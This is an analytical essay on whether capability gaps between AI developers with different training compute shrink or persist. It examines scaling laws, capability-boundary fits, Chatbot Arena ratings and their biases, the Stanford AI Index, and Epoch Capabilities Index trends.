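### The argument that gaps close

Gundlach and colleagues argue that gaps shrink for a deeper reason than the ceilings of tests. They start from a formula for training loss under the best use of compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader, whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 throughout. Both start with that budget, which the paper assumes buys about 10^20 FLOP, and both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the leader uses over 300,000 times as much compute. With an older estimate of the scaling-law exponent, 0.057, the difference peaks after about ten years.

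If even a growing compute ratio produces a shrinking gap in loss, a fixed ratio must do so too. When the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the formula gives

gap in loss = (10^0.155 − 1) × 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is the leader's compute. The gap falls by 30% each time both developers increase their compute tenfold, from about 0.061 when the leader uses 10^25 FLOP to 0.030 at 10^27. This is the same rate of decline as in the falling-slope scenario in the first section.

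Whether this means that capabilities converge depends on whether equal differences in loss are equally important. The same formula can be written as

log10(loss − 1.7) = log10(1070) − 0.155 × log10(C)

which is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. If capability depends on the logarithm of the remaining avoidable loss, a tenfold compute ratio gives the same gap forever. The loss formula is compatible with both answers, so the argument needs separate evidence about how loss relates to capability.

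Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. This amount is inversely proportional to the difference in loss, and in their scenario it grows from about 13 tokens at the peak to 30 after ten years. The calculation supports the claim that the models become harder to tell apart on ordinary text, but it is weak evidence about rare and difficult tasks, where a small difference in average loss may matter a great deal. They acknowledge this, and give arithmetic as an example of a skill that affects few tokens.

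The other is an S-curve relating loss to MMLU scores, fitted to Owen's data. No model in that dataset scored above 80%, and the fitted curve levels off there, so the two developers' scores must converge at 80% however different their models are. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, the highest possible success rate is 0.8^5, or 33%. The leader's advantage lasts longer on such tasks, but its maximum size is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues note that a higher ceiling would change the heights of these curves. The 80% ceiling reflects the models in the data and doesn't show where better models would level off.

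They call their result on real models inconclusive. They had no compute estimates and used parameter counts as a rough substitute, and on that measure the gap looked constant or growing. The largest gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell in 2023 and 2024, outside the path their model predicted. They did find strong convergence between the best models overall and the best ones costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, but that comparison is based on the cost of running a model, not the compute used to train it.

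The theory also assumes that both developers' models learn from the same distribution of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the theory holds for models trained on their own synthetic data or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can teach skills that human text doesn't contain. The scenario also gives both developers the same hardware improvements, which a developer under export limits may not get.

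### The best score attainable at a given compute

Denain's fit describes average models, while *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) estimates how high a well-trained model can score for its compute. A revised version includes models up to March 2026. Zhang, Jin and colleagues combine about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, with their own tests of over 2,000 models.

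Most of these models are variants of a much smaller number of base models. A base model has only been through pretraining, and other developers adapt it with their own post-training. Zhang and colleagues assign every variant the pretraining compute of its base model and ignore the compute used in post-training. They then fit an S-curve, which they call the capability boundary, to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. The fit penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the highest scores.

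Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because single results can be misleading. One variant of Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best variants scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but suggest that such unusually high scores can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions.

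To see whether the boundary moves, they grouped the leaderboard models into four periods by release date: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and checked whether about 98% of the next period's models fell below it.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP, all periods together | Movement between periods |
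|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 70% | Little |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56% | Little |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | Little |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some, mostly early |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 54% | Upwards, mostly at high compute |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of models below the old boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a loose test, because a result 2 points too low means that 4% of models beat the boundary instead of 2%, and a result more than 2 points too high is impossible. A boundary that ignored compute and used one number for every model was off by 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 points for the S-curve. The later models are stronger evidence. Among those from April 2024 to March 2026 that were not on the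 leaderboard, the best scores still fell below the old boundary, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5.

The stable boundary on GPQA is consistent with DeepSeek-V2's lead over GPT-4. The boundary at 10^24 FLOP is 42%, the same as DeepSeek-V2's score in Epoch AI's tests, and the first period includes everything up to June 2024, so the first fit already reflects the methods that put DeepSeek-V2 ahead. The study mainly covers the time after that improvement, and the three later periods on the leaderboard span only nine months.

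### Base models and post-trained models

More compute often goes with a lower score among base models, while the best scores among post-trained models rise much more consistently with compute. This is partly because a base model has only one official version, so its score reflects one developer's choice of data and methods. A larger model can easily score below a smaller one trained on better data. Dozens or hundreds of teams may adapt the same base model, and their best results are closer to what the model can do.

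Base models also score below their abilities on some tests. They are close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training produces the largest gains. Differences in how well base models follow instructions can therefore hide the effect of compute.

Because Zhang and colleagues constrain their S-curve never to fall, the evidence comes from its close fit to the scores of post-trained models, not from its upward shape alone. The number of attempts also varies widely, with 633 variants of Llama 3-8B in the leaderboard sample but only 26 of Llama 3-70B in the first period and fewer than ten in each later one. A high percentile is less sensitive to this than a maximum, but the boundary is still much less certain for large models, which matter most for the slope.

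### Whether the slope changes or only the level

Zhang and colleagues do not publish a separate compute slope for each period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, they found no clear change in level or slope. On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end. A change in level alone would have raised the log-odds equally at all compute levels, so the slope probably increased too, which would widen the gap for a fixed compute ratio.

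Other results in the paper make the maths trend harder to interpret. In a boundary fitted to frontier models, including closed ones, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute but MATH Level 5 scores did not. Denain found a slope of 17 points on the same maths test, so the maths result depends on the sample and on whether the fit is to average or top scores. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used an older set of tests, every benchmark was saturated by the third period, and extra compute brought little or no gain except on MMLU.

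They also fitted a model that uses parameters in place of compute and lets the effect of size change over time. The coefficient on the logarithm of size rose from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Larger Llama models clearly did better on MMLU-Pro, so an effect of zero is hard to believe and the early estimates are probably unreliable. The boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Recent models of that size can be heavily overtrained, which may be why they improved so much while models with little compute did not.

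If the logarithms are natural, the late coefficients imply that a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 99% on MATH Level 5 and 76% on MMLU-Pro. The smaller model would be 5 points behind on MATH Level 5 and 24 points behind on MMLU-Pro, even though size has a larger effect on the log-odds for MATH Level 5.

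## Chatbot Arena ratings and training compute

Arena ratings have no upper limit, whereas gaps in benchmark accuracy shrink as strong models approach 100%. If ratings rise by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should lose the same share of head-to-head votes in every generation.

Pimpale and colleagues tested how ratings relate to compute as part of a method for forecasting benchmark scores. They used the 38 open-weight models that had Arena ratings and were on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their figures for scaled compute leave out post-training and any extra computation a model uses to reason before answering.

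### A line through the strongest models

Pimpale and colleagues fitted their line only to frontier models. A model is on the compute frontier if no model with less compute has a higher rating, and on the date frontier if no earlier model has a higher rating. Ratings along both frontiers were close to a straight line (R² above 0.91).

The compute slope can be recalculated from the size, token count and rating listed for each model. Six models lie on the compute frontier, and a line fitted to them rises by about 55 points per tenfold increase in compute (R² = 0.91). The exact slope depends on the constants in the loss formula used to calculate scaled compute. At 55 points per tenfold increase, users would prefer the model with more compute about 54% of the time if it had three times as much, 58% if it had ten times as much, and 65% if it had a hundred times as much.

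All six models came out in mid-2024. Older models drop off the compute frontier because newer ones reached higher ratings with less compute. Their similar age makes the slope easier to interpret, since the six models share much of the same general progress in methods. But the fit covers only that period, so it can't show whether the slope was the same a year earlier or later.

The high R² is also less informative than it looks, because the frontier rule removes every model that does worse than a smaller one. The remaining ratings can only stay level or rise with compute. Suppose six models are evenly spaced in log compute, with the smallest three rated 1100 and the largest three rated 1200. A straight line fitted to these ratings has an R² of 0.77, even though ratings do not change with compute within either group.

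Selecting only the best models can also distort the slope. Many developers can afford to train a small model, so the best small model is chosen from a larger pool than the best large model. This raises the low end of the line and makes the slope too flat. Removing large models that performed badly has the opposite effect, and the published fit doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Forecasting from compute and from release date

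Pimpale and colleagues then tested whether these lines could predict the scores of later models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each group after the first using formulas fitted to all the earlier groups. Some forecasts predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the Arena rating or PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation that benchmarks share. The table shows the average error for frontier models over six benchmarks, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

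| Step between input and benchmark score | Error, from compute | Error, from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasts of benchmark scores were worst when they used compute to predict a model's Arena rating and then used that rating to predict its score, with errors of about 20 percentage points. Using release date instead of compute halved the error. Both methods predict scores from ratings in the same way, and that step works well with models' actual ratings, with an error of 0.080 across all models. Most of the error must therefore come from predicting ratings from compute.

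Better methods are one likely reason that a line fitted to old models underestimates new ones, because they raise a, the part of capability that doesn't depend on compute. With a slope of 55 points, Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress would put ratings 33 to 72 points above the old line after one year. Release date predicts ratings better than compute does because it reflects growth in both compute and methods.

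This can't be the whole explanation, though, because progress in methods should also have made the direct forecasts from compute less accurate, and those were slightly better than the forecasts from release date. Pimpale and colleagues caution that the errors are noisy because so few models are on the frontier. A line fitted to the few early models could easily have had an inaccurate slope.

The back-test is therefore a poor guide to how much compute matters. It mainly penalises changes in a, whereas the gap between two models of the same age depends on the slope, which could stay constant while a rises every year. But the result weakens the case for reading the straight line as the effect of compute, because release date, which doesn't itself make a model more capable, fits the ratings just as well and forecasts them better.

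Pimpale and colleagues based their final forecasts on release date because most developers of frontier models no longer disclose their training compute. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 77% and GPT-5.1 at about 76% in late 2025. By these figures, the forecast was about 10 percentage points too high, close to the error in the back-test.

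Top ratings have also risen faster than growth in training compute would predict. Stanford HAI puts the leading American model at 1405 points in February 2025 and 1503 in March 2026. At 55 points per tenfold increase in compute, that rise would have required about 60 times as much compute after 13 months. Even fivefold growth would explain only 38 of the 98 points. The rest presumably comes from better methods, computation spent after pretraining, and changes in the mix of models and voters.

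### What a gap in ratings measures

Rating gaps from different pools of models and voters aren't comparable, because the Bradley–Terry assumption that each model has one fixed strength is only roughly true. If one model is better at code and another at writing, the gap between them changes with the mix of questions. Pimpale and colleagues therefore interpret a forecast rating as a prediction of how a future model would do against the models of early 2025.

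Comparing gaps across several years is harder still, because old and new models are rarely matched against each other. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 are therefore compared mostly through a chain of opponents from the years between, and the errors at each link add up.

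Votes may also show little difference between models that differ a lot on difficult work. Suppose two models answer 80% of users' questions equally well, so each wins half the votes on those questions. On the other 20%, which are harder, the stronger model wins 80% of the time. Its overall win rate is 56%, a rating gap of about 42 points, but the gap on the hard questions alone is about 240 points. If both models improve until only 10% of questions are hard for either, the overall gap falls to about 21 points. The weaker model then appears to be catching up, even though the stronger one still wins 80% of the time on hard questions.

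*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models do on long tasks with real consequences. Its evidence is mostly the audit by Singh and colleagues, which examines how the site selects and samples models and doesn't measure persuasion. The back-test is evidence against the strong version of the paper's claim. Arena ratings predicted benchmark scores almost as well as PC-1 did (an error of 0.080, compared with 0.068), even though PC-1 is derived from benchmark scores. But the back-test covered open-weight models up to about the end of 2024, and its benchmarks were question sets, not long tasks.

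Length and formatting are another concern, because voters may prefer an answer that is long and neatly laid out even when its content is no better. Chatbot Arena's answer is style control, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

Style here means features that a program can count, such as length, headings, lists and bold text. The fit estimates the models' strengths together with γ, the weight voters give to these features. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a gap of 70 points. If A's answers are longer, and longer answers win 55% of votes against shorter ones of equal quality, then length accounts for 35 of those points and the gap with style control is about 35.

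According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), style control removes the bias from length and formatting. This seems too strong, because style control adjusts only for the features it counts, which don't include a confident or flattering tone. It may also remove some real quality, if users prefer longer answers because they are more complete. Ratings with and without style control are on different scales, so one shouldn't use a slope fitted to ratings without it to convert a style-controlled gap into a compute ratio.

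### Private testing and selective reporting

Singh and colleagues mainly object that Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and then publish only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private models from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site.

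If a developer tests several variants and publishes the best score, that score is too high on average, because it is likely to be partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants that had an average rating of 1200. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, which contradicts the gain of about 50 points from testing 20 in their fuller description.

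"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports two tests on Chatbot Arena itself. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059.

Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. It also objects that their simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model. Their paper does describe fitting that model to simulated votes, so this objection may concern an earlier version.

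A rough calculation supports Arena's figure of 11 points for luck alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard error of a rating as about 400/√n after n votes, or about 7 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical models should score about 2.25 standard errors above the average, or 16 points, which is close to Arena's figure and far below 50 or 100. The 17-point difference between the identical copies is also what one would expect from chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

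Larger gains are possible if the variants really differ. For the best of 20 to be 50 points above the average, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. The 38-point difference between the two larger Aya models is consistent with that spread, although some of it is probably chance. Arena reasonably defends the leaderboard by saying that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, but choosing the better variant still raises the rating with no additional pretraining compute. At 55 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 38-point gain corresponds to almost five times the compute. If the developers with the most compute also test the most variants, the estimated slope of rating against compute will be too steep.

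The programmer and writer Simon Willison pointed out that Arena's first public reply didn't address the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how much testing was behind a high rating. Arena has since said it will mark a published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

Access to the site's data could matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, keeping the training budget the same, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 200 points by the rating formula. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the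 judge, so the result may not carry over to real voters. The gain on the live site is probably much smaller, but even a tenth of the ArenaHard gain would be 20 points.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick first listed on the leaderboard shows how a developer can adapt a model to the site. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and then added Meta's public version. In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, published a leaderboard policy that allows only generally available models to be listed.

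Sampling error and private testing make a gap of 20 points hard to interpret. With 3,000 votes for each model, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points, and private testing could add another 10 or so at release. A gap of 50 points very probably reflects a real difference in what users prefer, but it isn't good evidence of a difference in compute, because it could still come from the choice of variant or from training on Arena data.

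### The gaps in Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI has tracked the style-controlled ratings of the leading American, Chinese, open-weight and closed models since 2023. It calculates percentage gaps by dividing the difference between two ratings by a rating. The last column below converts the gap in points to a predicted win rate, counting ties as half a win.

| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | Published percentage | Leader's win rate |
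|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (closed) and Vicuna-13B (open) | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | Top closed model and top open model | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | o1 (US) and DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (China) | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) and GLM-5 (open) | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

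The percentages have no meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged but reduce the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%. Stanford HAI gives two percentages for the 49-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, 3.4% in the text (the gap divided by GLM-5's rating) and 3.3% in the list of highlights (the gap divided by Claude's).

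The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The first figure is a difference in Arena ratings and the others are differences in test scores, so they are not comparable. On the Arena scale, the gap in May 2023 was over 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), which corresponds to a win rate of about 85% for the American model. The fall from 85% to 56% is large, but Stanford HAI's statement that the gap has "effectively closed" is an overstatement. Users still preferred the American model noticeably more often, and the gap was wider than it had been a year earlier.

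The compute ratio behind that gap is unknown, and the slope gives only a rough estimate of it. If compute alone explained the 39 points, a slope of 55 would imply that the American model used five times as much. A slope of 40 would imply more than nine times as much, and a slope of 70 less than four times. The slope comes from models released nearly two years before these, and the two developers differ in methods and data.

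The May 2023 comparison gives a rough check on whether the slope has changed. Vicuna-13B was a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B, which took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train (13 billion parameters and a trillion tokens). Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is about 270 times that, or 2.4 tenfold increases, so the 174-point gap works out to about 72 points per tenfold increase. The uncertainty in GPT-4's compute alone gives a range of 63 to 86. That is higher than the 55 points of mid-2024 and would fit a falling slope, but the 2023 figure compares just two models from different developers. Vicuna's developers also trained it on conversations that users had with ChatGPT, which probably narrowed the gap, while OpenAI's better methods probably widened it.

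## The Epoch Capabilities Index and training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also has no upper limit, but it draws on many benchmarks instead of votes from visitors to one website. Ho and colleagues fitted their capability numbers without any compute data. When they plotted these numbers against the logarithm of training compute, the points lay roughly on a straight line. The models they compared at similar compute budgets range from about 10^23 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the plot covers at least three and a half orders of magnitude.

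The straight-line relationship between capability and the logarithm of compute is partly a consequence of the index's formula. Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve to connect capability with benchmark scores because David Owen and others had found that scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. If a score equals both σ(m × log C + constant) and the index's σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), capability must be a linear function of log C. A formula of another shape would have stretched some parts of the scale and squeezed others. Ho and colleagues tried one alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). So the scores alone don't determine what counts as an equal step in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection and compares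 the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times with some benchmarks dropped at random, and the best capability score grew by a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included.

### The frontier trend and its break in 2024

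The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimated these rates by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of 17 successive record-holders released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors.

The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for when it did. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data, 90% of the early slopes were between 6 and 11 points a year, and 90% of the later slopes were between 13 and 18. The date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line did better than a straight line in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra parameters.

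Ho and colleagues had found much the same break in the trend with their own method, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is about 8 to 16 ECI points a year, at about 23 points per unit. The two results aren't independent, because their benchmark data largely overlap. Ho and colleagues' method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The record score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The highest score in these data is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.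 GPT-4 scored 126.2.

The early rate is 6 points in one analysis and 8 in the other, partly because the later analysis starts at GPT-4, which was unusually strong for its date. GPT-4 scored 3 points above the fitted line and, according to Epoch AI, held the record for about a year, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus then raised the record by only 0.3 points.

### Points per tenfold step along the frontier

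Converting points per year into points per tenfold increase in compute requires knowing how fast compute grew. If it grew fivefold a year, which is 0.7 tenfold increases on a log scale, the frontier would have gained about 11 points per tenfold increase before the break and 21 after it. The table shows how much these figures depend on the growth rate.

| Period and models | ECI points per year | Per tenfold step, compute growing 3× a year | Per tenfold step, 5× a year | Per tenfold step, 10× a year |
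|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records before April 2024 | 8 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| Records from April 2024 | 15 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-reasoning records, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Reasoning records since September 2024 | 14 | 29 | 20 | 14 |

For any constant growth rate in training compute, the gain per tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles. This calculation attributes all of a year's gains in frontier models to compute, although the arrival of reasoning models also changed much else. If compute were the only cause, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have gone from 11 points behind to 21 points behind.

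DeepSeek's models show how large that other change can be. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 with an ECI of 133.1. Four weeks later the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with an ECI of 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose only from 3.4 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If that increase explained the 6.6-point gain, a tenfold increase would add more than 90 points, which is implausible. Nearly all of the gain must come from a different kind of training and from the extra computation R1 uses when it answers.

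The same shift appears at the frontier. On the two lines in Epoch AI's later analysis, the expected record in mid-September 2024 was about 132.6 for a non-reasoning model and 137.3 for a reasoning model. At the average slope within model families, about 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the 4.7-point difference would have taken more than three times the compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves fit four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on the ECI, on METR's time horizons and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for these three was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast. Epoch AI could not tell whether the cause was heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, or the reasoning text itself, because all three arrived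 within a few months of each other.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a set of programming tasks on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. If more compute had become more valuable, one would expect progress on WeirdML to speed up too.

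The essay on the y-axis is more sceptical. It suggests that because people write benchmarks with current models in mind, the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement error that looks like an acceleration. That is possible, but it would have to explain why the break coincides so closely with a known change in how developers train models.

Compute growth is also uncertain for the period in which the trend steepened. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for any of the seven models that set records between October 2025 and June 2026, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Estimates for earlier models don't settle the growth rate either. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, estimated compute rose 24-fold and the ECI rose by 21 points, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, estimated compute rose only threefold and the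 ECI rose by 24 points, or 48 points per tenfold increase.

Frontier training compute would have had to grow about 20-fold a year after April 2024 for each tenfold increase to have kept adding 11 points to the index. Grok 4's 24-fold increase took more than two years, so faster growth in compute is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

### Separating better methods from more compute

Ho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating k, the gain from compute, from their model families and attributing all other gains to progress in methods. They write each model's capability as k × ln(training compute) + b, where b is the model's algorithmic quality. With k fixed, they can calculate b from a model's capability and compute, and the rise in b among successive frontier models measures how fast methods improve.

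GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released just under two years later, has a score of 2.22. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1.6 times as much training compute as GPT-4. With the average k of 0.168, the extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln(1.6), or 0.08 units, of the 0.62-unit gain. The other 0.54 units come from a rise in b of about 0.28 a year. Gaining 0.28 units from compute alone would take e^(0.28/0.168), or about 5, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about fivefold a year between these two models.

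Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.3 units a year across all the frontier models in their data, excluding those they considered distilled. A developer that never increased its compute would have gained about 7 ECI points a year. The compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year, but the plausible range is from no fall to 50-fold.

Most of that range comes from k. If k is smaller, compute accounts for less of the observed progress, so b has to rise faster. Matching a given rise in b also takes more compute. The table shows the effect of different choices.

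| Source of k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1 to 10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2 to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7 to 50× |

The lowest k is slightly more than half the highest, but using it instead multiplies the estimated saving in compute by more than seven. Ho and colleagues also ran a single regression of capability on compute and release date for all models. It gave a 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which implies a k of about 0.12. They trust that result less because compute grew as methods improved.

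Ho and colleagues also looked for the savings directly, by finding later models that reached the same range of capability with less compute. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The method is unreliable over short periods. They point out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with, by their figure, a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that to a year would give a saving of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

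Faster improvement in methods can account for the break of April 2024 without any change in the gain per tenfold increase in compute. If that gain is 9 points, fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 6.3 points a year. Better methods would then have added 1.7 points a year before the break and 8.7 after it. These gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.5 a year before the break and 9 a year after it, which seems a plausible result of the arrival of reasoning models. The same totals would also fit if the gain per tenfold increase in compute had doubled and methods had not improved, but DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence against that.

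### An assumption about scale

Ho and colleagues assume that the gap for a fixed compute ratio stays constant, so none of this is evidence that it does. In their formula, better methods raise b by the same amount for every developer that adopts them, whatever its compute.

Better methods could instead raise k, the gain in ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. If a new technique adds 5 points to every model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute stays 9 points behind. If the technique raises k from 9 to 12, the same developer falls 12 points behind, even though it uses the technique too. Progress would also look faster at large scale than at small scale. Ho and colleagues describe this possibility but say they lack the data to test it.

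Their appendix contains a rough version of the test. For each of several compute budgets, they took a model that had been at the frontier and tracked the best later models with similar compute, within a factor of about 1.4 either way. Capability rose by 1.6 units a year at the smallest budget, about 10^23 FLOP, by about 0.3 around 10^24, by 0.4 to 0.8 between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25, and by 0.2 to 0.4 at 2 to 3 × 10^25. It rose by 1.2 at about 4 × 10^26, but that figure comes from only three models. If progress were faster at larger scale, these rates should rise steadily with the budget, and they don't. However, the estimates are so noisy that they could easily hide a moderate effect of scale.

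### Pairs of models from the same date

A more direct check is to compare pairs of models released within five weeks of each other, one with roughly ten times the compute of the other, and see whether the gap within pairs changes from year to year. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published with its September 2026 data. Compute figures come from Epoch AI's model list and the estimates given earlier. For models in the same Llama family, the compute ratio is the ratio of their sizes.

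| Date | More compute | Less compute | Compute ratio | ECI gap | Approximate 90% interval | Gap per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | GPT-4 (June version) | Llama 2-70B | 26 | 8.4 | 1 to 16 | 6 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-70B | Llama 2-7B | 10 | 15.2 | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| Spring 2024 | Llama 3-70B | DeepSeek-V2 | 8 | −2.0 | −8 to 4 | −2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B | 9 | 4.7 | 3 to 10 | 5 |
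| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.1-8B | 9 | 10.1 | 2 to 21 | 11 |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 2.1 | 0 to 5 | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 8 | −3.1 | −5 to −1 | −4 |
| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 5.2 | 2 to 7 | 5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | 13 | 9.3 | 7 to 14 | 8 |

The interval for each pair combines Epoch AI's intervals for the two models as if their errors were independent, which is only roughly true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the fixed points of the scale and have no intervals of their own, so the intervals for pairs that include either model are misleadingly narrow.

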